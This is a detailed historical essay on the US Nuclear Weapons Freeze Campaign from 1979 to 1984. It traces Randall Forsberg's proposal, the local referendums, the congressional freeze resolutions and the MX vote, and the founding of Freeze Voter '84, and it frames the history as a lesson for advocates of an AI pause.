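# The Nuclear Freeze Campaign, the Democratic Party and the Lessons for an AI Pause

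## What the Freeze asked for and how it grew, 1979 to 1982

The Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign, or the Freeze, was a mass movement in the United States in the early 1980s. Its members wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to simultaneously stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In 2026 some people who want to halt the development of artificial intelligence treat it as a model. Lovely (2026), in *Freeze AI!*, urged them to copy it, and the organisers of Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* borrowed the word "freeze" for a protest on 20 October. Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, attacked the choice, quoting the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who called the freeze "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity." The founders of the Freeze sought support from both parties, and within four years the Democratic Party had included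 their demand in its platform.

### The end of détente

During the 1970s the two superpowers negotiated limits on their arsenals, in a period of easier relations called détente. Détente fell apart within a few months. In December 1979 NATO decided to put new Pershing II and cruise missiles in Europe, and later that month the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. *Dr Strangelove Lives On* (Evangelista, 2026) treats these events as a turning point for American protest. In January 1980 President Jimmy Carter withdrew SALT II, a treaty that would have capped both sides' long-range weapons, from the Senate. Carter was also pushing for the MX, a missile with ten warheads that could each strike a different target. According to Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With*, a presidential directive that year made "limited nuclear war" part of official policy.

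Many of the new weapons were "counterforce" weapons, accurate enough to destroy the other side's missiles before they could be launched. Critics feared that this would give each government a reason to fire first in a crisis.

### Forsberg's Call

Randall Forsberg, who started the Freeze, came to arms control by accident in 1968, when she took a temporary typing job at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and became fascinated by what she was typing. By 1979 she was a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and was setting up a small research organization, the Institute for Defense and Disarmament Studies. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Randall Forsberg, 1987* (1987), she described SALT II as a weak treaty that set ceilings on the next generation of weapons and eliminated none of them.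 She became convinced that supporters of arms control in Washington needed a public movement behind them, because even this treaty could fail in the Senate.

The peace movement was poorly placed to provide one. It consisted of a few hundred mostly pacifist groups, whose demands ranged from cancelling a single weapon to total disarmament. Several of the larger groups, including the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation, wanted a moratorium on American weapons alone. In December 1979 Forsberg gave a ten-minute speech to some 600 people at the annual meeting of Mobilization for Survival, an anti-nuclear coalition. She told them to unite behind one moderate demand and to make it bilateral, so that it would bind the Soviet Union as well as the United States. If they did, she said, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you." Forsberg recalled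 the speech in an interview with the historian Lawrence Wittner, whose article (Wittner, in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*) is the fullest short account of the campaign.

Peace group leaders asked for a written version. Forsberg's four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" came out in April 1980 under the names of her institute, the Quaker committee and two religious peace groups, Clergy and Laity Concerned and the Fellowship of Reconciliation. The two governments, she wrote, already had some 50,000 nuclear weapons between them and planned to build 20,000 more. They should stop. Drawing on the Call and on Forsberg's later writing, the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze* lists the activities that would have ended:

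- production of uranium-235 and plutonium for weapons;
- nuclear test explosions;
- fabrication and assembly of warheads;
- testing, production and deployment of missiles designed to carry nuclear warheads;
- testing, production and deployment of new types of aircraft, or additional aircraft, designed primarily to deliver nuclear weapons.

Each side could maintain its existing weapons and replace worn-out ones until a later agreement removed them. New submarines could replace old ones one for one if they carried only existing missiles. Aircraft that could drop either nuclear or conventional bombs were harder to deal with, and Forsberg was prepared to leave them out of the freeze if nobody could find a way to check them. No authoritative text settled these details, and the versions that towns, states and members of Congress later took up differed in scope.

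Forsberg wanted the freeze to be bilateral partly for military reasons. She held that the two arsenals were roughly equal, so stopping both would preserve the balance and keep out the new counterforce weapons. She also wanted the halt to be complete. In *Bilateral nuclear-weapon freeze*, an article for *Scientific American*, she argued that a ban covering production, testing and deployment together would be easier to verify by satellite and on-site inspection.

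The rest of her reasoning was about how to involve the public. She thought unilateral proposals put Americans off, and total disarmament sounded utopian. Campaigns against a single weapon led to technical arguments and did not seem worth the trouble. Talk of nuclear war left audiences in despair unless it was followed by a concrete first step they could work for. The goal, she told a reporter for Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable*, "had to be simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people."

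Governments had discussed freezes before. The United States formally proposed a partial one in 1964, and Soviet leaders turned it down because it would have fixed them in second place. In 1979 Mark Hatfield, a Republican senator from Oregon, offered a freeze amendment to SALT II. The Soviet refusal points to the hardest problem with a freeze, which is that a government that believes it is behind has no reason to accept one. By 1982 the American government believed, or at least said, that it was behind. The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982) set out the conservative case that the Soviet Union was ahead, that a freeze would leave it with no incentive to bargain its lead away, and that nobody could properly verify a freeze. Some supporters of SALT objected for a different reason. They thought a comprehensive freeze would take many years to negotiate and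 would draw attention away from a treaty that both sides had already signed.

### A plan that put elections last

Forsberg and another activist, George Sommaripa, drew up a four-stage strategy for 1980 to 1984. Organisers would first win over the peace groups, then the major interest groups. Next they would run a broad public education programme aimed at Middle America, and only after that would they take the issue into electoral politics.

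In March 1981 the campaign's first national conference, at Georgetown University in Washington, adopted a similar sequence. The campaign would demonstrate the potential of the idea, build public support, put pressure on policymakers and start a national debate, and finally make the freeze an objective of national policy. Randy Kehler, a Massachusetts organiser whom the campaign chose as its national coordinator, explained the order in a 1987 WGBH interview, *Nuclear Freeze at the Local Level*, saying that veterans of earlier movements expected to "get creamed in Washington" if they went there without solid support around the country.

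The delegates at Georgetown also argued about how much to ask for. Some wanted to use the freeze to open a wider attack on militarism, including American interventions in the Third World. Forsberg hoped the freeze would eventually lead to that, but the conference kept to the single demand. *Calling to Halt*, Macmillan's history of the campaign, quotes her as wanting the movement "very middle class." Kehler had spent 22 months in prison for refusing to cooperate with the Vietnam draft, so the campaign had to be careful about its image. The organisers turned down offers of office space from East Coast peace groups and put their headquarters in St. Louis.

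### From western Massachusetts to Central Park

The first electoral test came four years ahead of schedule, which displeased the national leaders. Kehler had read about Hatfield's amendment in 1979 and thought he could discuss it with his neighbours. From January 1980 he and other activists collected more than 12,000 signatures to put a mutual halt to the arms race to an advisory vote that November in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts. Voters approved it on the day that Ronald Reagan won the presidency.

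Three figures for the result are in circulation. The freeze won 59 percent of the votes cast across the three districts, 59 of the 62 towns that voted on it, and 30 of the 33 communities where Reagan beat Carter. Organisers emphasised the last figure most, as proof that Reagan's victory was no mandate for an arms buildup. It shows support across party lines, but also that people could vote for a freeze and for a candidate who opposed one on the same ballot. Kehler himself thought that voters had not connected the two. The freeze had wide support but little salience, meaning that it carried little weight when people chose a candidate.

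After the election, Kehler telephoned news desks until three in the morning with almost no success. Word spread through peace groups and churches instead. Activists distributed several hundred thousand copies of the Call in 1980, and in March 1981 the freeze proposal came before New England town meetings, where residents vote on local business in person. *Calling to Halt* counts sixteen towns in Vermont and New Hampshire that passed it that spring. The activist Arnie Alpert recalled a few more, 15 to 18 in Vermont and three in New Hampshire, in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Arnie Alpert, 1987* (1987).

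Reagan's first year in office turned a regional effort into a national one. The administration pressed ahead with the MX, the B-1 bomber and a new submarine missile as part of the largest peacetime defense budget in American history. Its officials also talked about nuclear war as survivable. One predicted recovery in two to four years and said that everyone would make it "if there are enough shovels to go around." Activists joked that the campaign doubled in size every time Reagan opened his mouth. Forsberg disliked the idea that Reagan had created the movement, and the speech, the Call and the Massachusetts petition did all come before his election. But the campaign grew from a few hundred groups to thousands only afterwards, helped also by huge demonstrations in Western Europe in the autumn of 1981.

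Scholars of protest use the term political opportunity structure for the features of a political system that affect how easy and effective protest is, such as divisions among the powerful, influential allies and points of access. Most of these features favored the Freeze. Its endorsers included George Kennan, an architect of Cold War policy, the former CIA director William Colby and the former defense secretary Clark Clifford, so the foreign policy establishment was visibly split. Citizens could vote on the arms race through town meetings and ballot initiatives without Washington's permission. But the campaign had no access to the White House, which would have to initiate any treaty.

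In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings voted for a freeze. Cornwall considered it between items on a firehouse furnace and land for a parking lot, and Northfield rejected it by one vote. Some residents complained that towns should not advise a president on foreign policy. The national press, which had ignored the campaign for two years, now reported it as if it had appeared suddenly. In April a separate educational group organised "Ground Zero Week," during which millions of people in 650 communities attended talks, vigils and films on the effects of nuclear war.

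On 12 June 1982 a crowd marched from the United Nations to Central Park in New York in what was then the largest political demonstration in American history. Estimates of its size run from 750,000 to a million. A broad alliance of peace, religious and professional groups timed the march for a UN special session on disarmament. Kehler stressed that the march did not belong to the Freeze, although freeze banners were everywhere. The Freeze campaign also delivered petitions with more than 2.3 million American signatures to the US and Soviet missions at the UN.

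That autumn the freeze was on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties, covering about a third of the US electorate. Wittner calls it the largest referendum on a single issue in the country's history. Wisconsin voted yes in September. In November eight of the other nine states did too: California, Massachusetts, Michigan, Montana, New Jersey, North Dakota, Oregon and Rhode Island. The freeze lost in only three of the cities and counties. The National Academies count is smaller, with 25 wins on 28 ballots in November, but the success rate is roughly nine in ten in both counts.

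None of these votes bound anyone in Washington. California's Proposition 12 only required the governor to send a letter to the president and other federal officials. Its campaign was still professionally run. Harold Willens, a millionaire businessman, paid for media consultants and direct mail, and supporters gathered more than 700,000 signatures when they needed a little over 300,000. Willens insisted on wording that promised verification of Soviet compliance. He also cut a clause about spending the savings on social needs, because polls suggested it might lose the measure nearly 10 percent of the vote. He may have been too cautious, since voters in Michigan and New Jersey approved versions with such a clause.

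After the November vote, the campaign put together a delegation of scientists, religious leaders and politicians and asked to meet Reagan. Kehler recalled that the reply was a one-paragraph form letter thanking them for supporting the president.

### Who supported it

Apart from fundamentalist denominations, every major religious body in the country backed the freeze, including the National Council of Churches, the Methodists, Presbyterians, Episcopalians and Lutherans, and the Synagogue Council of America. The Roman Catholic bishops were probably the most valuable allies, because they were hard to dismiss as part of the left. The bishops did not all agree about nuclear weapons. In 1976 they had declared it wrong even to threaten an attack on civilians, but in December 1981 Cardinal Terence Cooke of New York wrote that deterrence was "morally tolerable" while the nation sincerely looked for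 something better. A bilateral freeze was compatible with both views, since it would stop the buildup and leave the existing deterrent in place. In May 1983 the bishops issued *The Challenge of Peace*, a pastoral letter on war and peace, which Kehler counted as an endorsement.

Organised labor had been hawkish for most of the Cold War, yet 25 national unions and their federation, the AFL-CIO, endorsed the freeze. So did the American Nurses Association, the National Education Association, the U.S. Conference of Mayors and many organisations that had never taken a position on defense. By November 1983, more than 370 city councils and one or both houses of 23 state legislatures had endorsed it. Activism was weaker in the South than in the North and West, but the campaign had busy chapters in conservative places too. In Lincoln, Nebraska, organisers told farmers that money for missiles was coming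 out of agricultural programmes.

Opinion polls also showed broad support. In an AP/NBC poll in April 1982, 74 percent supported a verifiable bilateral freeze and 18 percent opposed it. Five polls in 1983 averaged 72 percent in favor and 20 percent against, almost unchanged from six polls the year before. Kehler recalled no significant difference between Republicans and Democrats.

It is less certain how firm this support was. In a *Newsweek* poll of March 1982, 60 percent favoured a freeze while 43 percent had not heard of the campaign, so at least a few respondents favoured a freeze without having heard of the campaign. A *New York Times*/CBS poll was more awkward for the movement. It found 72 percent in favour, but the numbers roughly reversed when the question stipulated that a freeze would lock in a Soviet advantage. Most Americans wanted a freeze between equals, and the Reagan administration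 disputed that the two sides were equal.

The campaign had planned to turn to elections last, but by the end of 1982 candidates were already taking up the issue, and senators Edward Kennedy and Hatfield had put a freeze resolution before Congress in March. Some activists worried that members of Congress would pay lip service to the freeze and that volunteers would then go home. This is usually called co-optation, in which politicians adopt a movement's language or its people while weakening or dropping its demands. Absorption is a wider process, in which a party takes up a movement's demand, leaders and volunteers until the fate of the demand depends on that of the party. It can happen even when the party is sincere. Kehler saw little sign of either in the towns, because the freeze belonged to no party there. In Congress, he said, "the Democrats seized hold of it and the Republicans shunned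 it."

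## How Congress rewrote the demand, 1982 to 1983

The organisers had planned to take the freeze into electoral politics at the end of a strategy that ran to 1984. Senator Edward Kennedy, a Massachusetts Democrat, did so two years earlier. On 10 March 1982 he and Mark Hatfield introduced a freeze resolution in the Senate, and two Massachusetts congressmen, the Democrat Edward Markey and the Republican Silvio Conte, introduced the same text in the House. A freeze resolution sets out what Congress thinks American negotiators should aim for. The House voted on one in August 1982 and again in May 1983, and the Senate voted in October 1983. By the time the House passed its version, members had changed it so much that supporters and opponents both claimed to have won.

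### Who wrote the resolution

Douglas Waller, an aide to Markey, recalled in WGBH's *Congress under the New Reagan Administration* that voters kept asking Kennedy about the freeze when he visited Massachusetts. This surprised Kennedy, because the economy was heading into recession and the public seldom stayed interested in foreign policy for long. Hatfield had the same experience in Oregon, and he had his own 1979 amendment to build on.

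Markey was working on a bill to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries. He concluded that the United States could hardly persuade others to do without the bomb while it and the Soviet Union kept adding to their arsenals. In early 1982 he sent his administrative assistant, Peter Franchot, to a freeze movement meeting in Denver to see whether a freeze had political potential. Franchot came back excited and told Markey to take the lead with a resolution.

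Both offices then asked arms control experts what was wrong with the idea. Waller was sceptical at first, as were most congressional staff, who were used to getting such proposals from the State Department or a Washington think tank. They wanted to know how anyone would carry out a freeze or verify it. But Kennedy recalled in Boston Magazine's *The Making of the Remaking of Edward M. Kennedy* (2009) that the experts "couldn't give me a good response to the question of 'why not?'"

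People disagreed about how much the Freeze campaign had to do with the resolution. *Simple And Compelling*, a *Harvard Crimson* article from the following week, attributed it to "intense lobbying" by the campaign. Kennedy said that he liked the organisers' direction from the start but did not commit to a specific proposal, because he "wanted to maintain the option of doing something else." His office then wrote its own draft. In April 1982 the Federation of American Scientists wrote that Kennedy and Hatfield had "shaped the vehicle" for the popular revolt. The senators controlled the wording, although the idea and the public support came from the movement.

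Kennedy was effectively already running for president, and the freeze gave him a popular cause on which to oppose Reagan. He also had some chance of winning Republican votes. Kennedy's aide Parker (2010) recalled that the Republicans were not united and that Kennedy's office could count on reaching moderates such as Hatfield.

The campaign gained national attention. Kennedy's staff called nearly every arms control expert in the country and filled an auditorium at American University with reporters, religious leaders and former officials. Kennedy was not on the Senate committees for foreign policy or defense, so he held an unofficial hearing, with Hiroshima survivors among the witnesses. He and Hatfield also produced a book on the freeze in two or three weeks. In the House, Markey spent days phoning colleagues and signed up more than 100 cosponsors. About 20 senators signed on. Most of the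 early cosponsors were Democrats, and a few were liberal Republicans.

Waller thought the White House could have ignored a resolution from almost anyone but Kennedy, a likely opponent in 1984. Secretary of State Alexander Haig attacked the freeze the next day. Waller said that by sponsoring the freeze, Kennedy had "thrust it into presidential politics," and the administration's attacks brought it still more press attention.

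### Three versions of the freeze

The table compares Forsberg's proposal with the resolution Kennedy and Hatfield introduced and the one the House passed fourteen months later. The Forsberg column combines the Call's short wording with the details she gave elsewhere.

| | Forsberg's Call, 1980 | Kennedy–Hatfield, March 1982 | House text, May 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main request | Adopt a "mutual freeze" | "Decide when and how to achieve" a freeze | Pursue "the objective of negotiating" an immediate freeze, and decide when and how to achieve it |
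| Military balance | Assumes rough equality | Sets no condition | Requires "essential equivalence" now and in future |
| What would stop | Testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons, and of missiles and new aircraft built mainly to carry them | Testing, production and further deployment of warheads, missiles and other delivery systems | The same, plus air defenses against nuclear bombers and systems that threaten missile submarines |
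| Submarines | New ones may replace old ones if they carry existing missiles | No mention | Do not count as delivery systems |
| Worn-out weapons | Each side may replace them with the same type | No mention | Each side may replace them one for one with the same type |
| Reductions | A later step | Follow the freeze, through annual percentages or equally effective means | Must follow within a "reasonable, specified period of time," or the freeze ends |
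| Verification | Satellites and on-site inspection | "Verifiable," without details | Cooperative measures, including on-site inspection where appropriate |

The first draft in Congress already contained an important concession. Forsberg wanted the two governments to adopt a freeze, but Kennedy and Hatfield asked them to decide when and how to achieve one, which left the timing to an administration that did not want a freeze. A president could comply by deciding that the right moment had not come. This wording was also easier to defend, because supporters could tell staff who asked how a freeze would work that negotiators would settle it.

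In other respects the senators stayed close to the Call, putting the freeze first and reductions second. Their proposed freeze was broader than Forsberg's in one way, because "other delivery systems" could cover aircraft that she was willing to leave out. They did not mention the production of uranium and plutonium for weapons, which her fuller version would have banned.

The House text's exceptions for submarines and worn-out weapons brought the freeze closer to Forsberg's plan, while its clauses on air defense and on threats to missile submarines broadened it. Critics had warned that American bombers and submarines would become more vulnerable if the Soviet Union could keep improving its defenses against them. The National Academies account points out that including those defenses met this objection but made a freeze harder to verify and negotiate.

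Other amendments protected the American buildup. According to Voteview's roll-call summary, *98th Congress > House > Vote 83*, until both countries had ratified an agreement, the resolution would not prevent the United States from modernising and deploying weapons for its deterrent. A similar clause covered systems that could carry either nuclear or conventional weapons. Another preserved NATO's 1979 decision to put new missiles in Europe if there was no agreement with Moscow.

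These clauses may have had very little legal effect, since a bilateral freeze binds neither country until both accept it, and Forsberg had never asked the United States to stop alone. They mattered more politically. Organisers wanted to use a vote for the freeze as an argument against the MX and the other new weapons, but the amended resolution made clear that members could vote for both the freeze and the weapons.

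### The defeat of August 1982

The administration's supporters in Congress answered Kennedy and Hatfield with a freeze resolution of their own. Henry Jackson, a hawkish Democrat from Washington state, and John Warner, a Republican from Virginia, sponsored it. It called for a freeze at "equal and sharply reduced" levels, so the two countries would cut their arsenals before freezing them. Reagan endorsed it on 31 March, three weeks after the American University press conference.

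*Nuclear Freeze* (Lowenthal and Freedman, 1982), a briefing for members of Congress, traced the difference to a disagreement over which side was ahead. Kennedy and Hatfield held that the arsenals were roughly equal and should therefore be frozen immediately. Jackson and Warner thought that the Soviet Union had advantages that the United States had to correct first. Their version would have let the American programmes continue during negotiations. Critics replied that it would also let the Soviet Union keep building, which would make reductions harder to agree. Lowenthal and Freedman observed that by the end of 1982 the idea of a freeze had become less controversial than whether it should come before or after reductions.

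This made it possible to support "a freeze" while opposing the movement's proposal. In the Senate, the Foreign Relations Committee voted 12 to 5 on 9 June for a resolution that praised Reagan's plan for the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START) and did not mention a freeze. In September, a Judiciary subcommittee concluded that even this resolution was an unconstitutional use of congressional power.

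The House Foreign Affairs Committee was friendlier, voting 28 to 8 on 23 June for a resolution calling for a freeze on testing, production and deployment, followed by reductions. The committee made the freeze a goal of START, which tied it to Reagan's negotiations. The resolution also urged the United States to approve SALT II if it could adequately verify the treaty.

The full House took up this resolution on 5 August. Opponents offered a substitute that put reductions to equal levels first and the freeze second. The movement lost when the House accepted this substitute by 204 votes to 202. Members then refused, by 229 to 175, to send the resolution back to committee, and passed the amended version by 273 to 125. It still supported a freeze, but only after reductions, as Reagan wanted.

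Waller said that his side lost by one vote. The margin was two, but if one member had switched, the vote would have been 203 to 203, and a tie would have defeated the substitute. The near miss helped the campaign because local groups need a definite goal, as Waller said, and changing one vote in the House was a very definite one.

### Forty-two hours of debate

After the November elections, freeze supporters claimed a net gain of 20 to 30 seats in the House. They came back early in 1983 with House Joint Resolution 13, sponsored by Clement Zablocki, the Wisconsin Democrat who chaired the Foreign Affairs Committee. The resolution looked likely to pass, but when debate opened in March, the Democrats had trouble explaining what it would do.

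A joint resolution can become law if both chambers pass it and the president signs it, so opponents asked whether this one would bind the negotiators in Geneva. Supporters gave different answers. Henry Hyde, an Illinois Republican who led the opposition, told Zablocki that he was standing on two stools, one binding and one not, and that they were moving apart. *The nuclear freeze resolution*, Mackay's report for the magazine *Illinois Issues*, also quotes Robert Michel, the House Republican leader, complaining that after thirteen hours the sponsors were "totally confused as to what their own resolution meant."

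The Democratic leaders still won the early votes, some of them barely. According to Papers Past's *Decks cleared for N-arms freeze plea*, a news agency report from that March, the House voted 215 to 209 against letting Reagan choose between negotiating a freeze and negotiating his own reductions, and 226 to 195 against an exemption from the freeze. The leaders then suddenly put off the final vote.

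Opponents used the delay to add amendments. On 21 April the House voted 214 to 194 to shorten the debate, which eliminated about 40 amendments, according to Oregon Daily Emerald's *Nuclear freeze nears a final vote in House* (1983). Speaker Thomas O'Neill predicted that the freeze would win by 50 to 100 votes, but the leaders postponed the decision again. By the end the House had spent 42 hours over six days on the resolution. Paul Simon, an Illinois Democrat who supported it, lost patience and said it was "basically a message to the president" and the House should send it and get on with other business.

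On 4 May, just before the final vote, opponents won their most important change. Elliott Levitas, a Georgia Democrat, proposed that the freeze end unless reductions followed within a "reasonable, specified period of time." The American and Soviet negotiators would set the period. The House accepted the amendment by 221 to 203, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*.

There was a reasonable argument for the Levitas amendment, because its deadline would answer the old objection that a freeze would leave Moscow with no reason to accept cuts. But either government could also end the freeze by refusing to agree on reductions and waiting for the deadline. Forsberg wanted the halt to last while the two sides worked out how to disarm, whereas the amendment would let the arms race restart if they failed to agree.

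The House then passed the resolution by 278 votes to 149. Supporters pointed out that the freeze still came before the reductions, the point on which they had lost in August. Michel announced that "the pure 'freeze' has lost." In a statement the next day, Reagan said that an immediate freeze was "fundamentally flawed" but that the Levitas amendment was "especially welcome" (Reagan Library 1983). Mackay judged that the text neither endorsed Reagan's policy nor fully repudiated it, which seems fair. The resolution was also very unlikely to become law, because the Republicans controlled the Senate and Reagan would almost certainly have vetoed it.

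### The MX vote

Twenty days later, on 24 May, the House voted 239 to 186 to approve spending on the MX, one of the missiles that a freeze would have stopped (Voteview, *98th Congress > House > Vote 123*). Congress had already appropriated the money for buying missiles and for engineering work on a way to base them, but it could not be spent without this further approval.

At least 82 House members voted for the freeze resolution and then for the MX missile. The resolution received 278 votes and the MX 239, a total of 517, which is 82 more than the 435 seats in the House. The real number was higher if any members voted for neither. By the same calculation, at least 64 members supported both the Levitas amendment and the final resolution.

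These 82 members cast almost 30 percent of the votes for the freeze resolution, which would have had 196 votes without them. They also cast more than a third of the votes for the MX, which won by 53 votes. If 27 of them had voted against the missile, it would have lost by 213 to 212.

Some of them may have been sincere, since a member could support a halt by both countries and still want the United States to keep building weapons until the Soviet Union agreed to one. The administration argued that new missiles gave Moscow a reason to negotiate, although critics thought these "bargaining chips" wasted money or made reductions harder. Many voters also wanted both a buildup and arms control. Waller recalled polls in which people supported Reagan's military buildup as long as it did not undermine arms control.

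Still, the freeze resolution gave these members an easy way to satisfy their constituents. It cancelled no weapon, eliminated no jobs and required nothing of the president. The MX vote was much better evidence of whether a member would stop the arms race, because it released money for a missile. The Christian Science Monitor's *House vote shows MX support slipping* (1983) reported that by July the majority for the missile had shrunk to 220 to 207 on an attempt to cut production money, so some votes on the MX could be changed.

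### The Senate puts it aside

The Senate took up the freeze that autumn, along with a new rival proposal. Several moderate senators favoured a "build-down," under which each country could deploy new warheads if it retired a larger number of old ones, set at two for each new one in the first version. This appealed to senators who wanted to shrink arsenals but keep modernising them. In September the Foreign Relations Committee had no majority for either proposal and sent both to the full Senate without its support.

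On 31 October Kennedy offered the freeze as an amendment to a bill raising the limit on government debt. Robert Dole, a Kansas Republican, moved to table it, which would kill it without a direct vote on its merits. The motion passed 58 to 40, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 98th Congress > Senate > Vote 317*. The Senate then voted 84 to 13 against tabling the build-down, on condition that its sponsors withdraw it afterwards. Senators who had just voted against the freeze could therefore show support for arms control without adopting anything.

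Kennedy's side had not expected to win, but it wanted every senator on record before the election year began. The 40 votes against tabling were about twice the number of senators who had supported the Kennedy–Hatfield resolution in the spring of 1982, according to Time's *Congress and the White House agonize over arms control*. Those 40 senators may not all have been committed supporters, because a senator can vote against tabling simply to keep a debate going.

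### Did the compromises help?

Maar argues that politicians undermined the campaign by using the freeze's popularity to win elections and then compromising on the resolution itself. The resolution's text supports part of this argument, because in it the House promised not to interfere with American modernisation. At least 82 of the members who voted for the resolution later voted to fund the MX missile.

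But Maar gives too little weight to the resolution's opponents. According to the National Academies, most of them supported Reagan's policy, and they tried to delay the resolution and load it with amendments until the simple idea disappeared. Democratic leaders defeated several of these attempts but failed to stop others, partly because their own party was divided, as the Levitas amendment showed. The sponsors lost control of the text while they needed votes from members who only half agreed with them, which is different from a party taking over a demand and quietly dropping it.

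The case for compromise starts with those votes. In August 1982 a text closer to what the movement wanted won 202 votes, too few to pass. Waller recalled that more moderate Democrats and Republicans joined during that year, including some who had voted for Reagan's first defense budgets. A resolution that required them to oppose the buildup would have driven many of them away. The final vote in 1983 was still somewhat bipartisan. Democrats had won only 269 seats in 1982, so some of the 278 yes votes must have come from Republicans. The Illinois delegation, however, split along party lines except for one Democrat who voted no.

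Supporters could also argue that even a weak resolution put pressure on the White House. After Kennedy and Hatfield announced their resolution in 1982, Reagan's aide Robert McFarlane organised officials from the Pentagon, the State Department and the CIA to argue against it around the country. He told Wittner that the movement "could undermine congressional support" for new nuclear weapons. But this effort began before the House added its exemptions, so it is evidence that introducing a resolution put pressure on the White House, and much weaker evidence that the later concessions did. By May 1983 Reagan could welcome part of the text.

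The movement may also have influenced votes on weapons. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, credited it with prompting Congress to refuse money for immediate production of the MX missile in December 1982. They called this the first successful rebellion against a major weapons programme in American history. But Congress had other reasons to refuse. In March 1982 a Senate Armed Services subcommittee had voted 9 to 0 to withhold production money until the administration found a suitable way to base the missile. Lowenthal and Freedman treated that opposition as separate from the argument over a freeze.

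The compromises also made it harder for organisers to tell which legislators opposed them. In April 1982 FAS had suggested that the freeze could become a "nuclear right to life movement," whose supporters would punish legislators who stood in their way. But 278 members supported the resolution, including dozens who voted for the MX, so freeze supporters could not tell from that vote whom to punish.

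The campaign tried to solve this problem at its national conference in December 1983. Delegates decided to ask Congress to suspend funding for testing nuclear warheads, and for testing and deploying new ballistic missiles and anti-satellite weapons, as long as the Soviet Union stopped the same activities. Negotiations on a complete freeze would follow. This plan was narrower than the freeze the House had endorsed, but it would have stopped actual programmes. Members could no longer support the campaign and also vote for the MX, and the number of freeze supporters in Congress fell.

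## How the campaign entered elections and the Democratic platform, 1983 to 1984

By the summer of 1983 the Freeze had won nearly all of its referendums and a vote in the House, but the arms buildup went on. The campaign's leaders concluded that they would have to replace some politicians as well as persuade others. They set up Freeze Voter '84, a political action committee (PAC), which is an organisation that raises money to elect or defeat candidates. Forsberg, whose original plan had put elections last, became its president.

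Accounts disagree about when Freeze Voter was founded. Swarthmore College Peace Collection's *Freeze Voter Records*, an archivist's history of the committee, dates the founding to the campaign's fourth convention, in St. Louis in June 1983. The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* dates it to the fourth annual conference that December, where more than 500 delegates committed themselves to electing pro-freeze candidates. The committee hired its executive director, Bill Curry, in November, so it probably existed by June and won the delegates' backing in December.

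### Arguments for and against

Langille (1984), in *US, Canada to make peace an election issue*, explained the organisers' reasoning to Canadian activists. About 70 percent of Americans supported a freeze and some 11 million had voted for one, yet many of them seemed ready to re-elect Reagan. Freeze Voter's leaflets listed the marches, petitions and referendums, then the missiles and bombers that the government was building anyway. The organisers wanted to make the issue matter more to voters. They planned to find freeze supporters door to door, ask them for money or time, and get them to vote for candidates who agreed with them. Members of Congress would then have something to lose if they voted for a freeze and then for the MX missile.

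The law required a separate organisation, because any group that intended to raise or spend more than $1,000 to elect or defeat a federal candidate had to register as a PAC. Freeze Voter therefore had its own board. It opened its headquarters in Washington, while the campaign kept its national office in St. Louis.

Peace groups had traditionally stayed out of elections, and some activists thought they should continue to. Tim Redmond and Steve Stallone argued against electoral work in *It's About Times*, the newspaper of the Abalone Alliance, a Californian antinuclear network. Their argument was part of an exchange that began with *Senator Alan Cranston* (1983). They pointed out that the House had passed a weak freeze resolution and then funded the MX. They thought members had voted for the freeze so they could tell people they had. They warned that activists who let politicians divert their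 energies into campaigns could expect to be "stabbed in the back."

Redmond and Stallone also made an economic argument, citing research for socially responsible investors on what a freeze would have cost military contractors in 1981. Martin Marietta would have lost 39 percent of its $546 million in Pentagon contracts, Lockheed 32 percent and Rockwell 23 percent. A senator whose state depended on such companies had good reason to endorse a freeze in speeches but avoid one in practice. Redmond and Stallone did not tell readers to stay at home on election day, but they wanted them to vote "without illusions."

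Canadian peace groups were also preparing for an election, but chose to endorse nobody. They collected petition signatures in each district and used them to pressure all the candidates. Langille attributed this partly to party discipline. Canadian members of parliament were expected to vote with their party, so electing a sympathetic individual achieved little, and the one party that opposed the cruise missile was too small to win. Langille thought that neutrality risked little but would produce few results the movement could take credit for. American legislators had individual voting records, so activists could reward or punish them one at a time, in principle in both parties.

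### Money, volunteers and targets

Freeze Voter began with no budget, office or staff. By April 1984 it planned to raise $1.5 million nationally and expected its state committees to raise another $500,000. It eventually raised nearly $3.5 million, according to the Swarthmore College Peace Collection, which made it the country's thirteenth largest PAC outside business and labor. By election day it had 20 full-time national staff, 40 affiliated committees in 32 states and 20,000 volunteers.

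In October 1983 about 15,000 people took part in local sponsored walks for the freeze. The Press' *Americans walk for N-freeze* (1983) reported that 169 walks raised about $610,000 in pledges and cash, roughly $5 from each sponsor. Freeze Voter raised more than five times as much for the elections, some of it also locally. Its Minnesota affiliate alone took in about $104,000 before the general election, according to filings with the FEC, the federal election regulator.

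Experienced people moved into electoral work along with the money. Chip Reynolds took leave from the campaign's staff to help start the committee and later became its director. Freeze Voter also recruited a "Freeze Corps" of people who volunteered full-time for several months. Most volunteers gave a Saturday, when they met in teams of ten, had a short training session and spent the day canvassing one neighbourhood. The organisers planned ten of these days, four weeks apart, to find the most promising areas early and return to them before the vote. They hoped to recruit a million people, including those who only gave money, and the 20,000 volunteers were a small fraction of that.

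Freeze Voter offered candidates trained volunteers, pollsters, speechwriters, lawyers and media advisers, but no cash. A good voting record was not enough to earn this help. The organisers looked for races in which the candidates clearly disagreed about the freeze, the result was likely to be close, and the district had enough freeze supporters to affect it. They also favoured incumbents with influential posts on committees dealing with defense spending or foreign relations. On this basis they expected to endorse about 30 House candidates, six to ten Senate candidates and one of the Democrats running for president.

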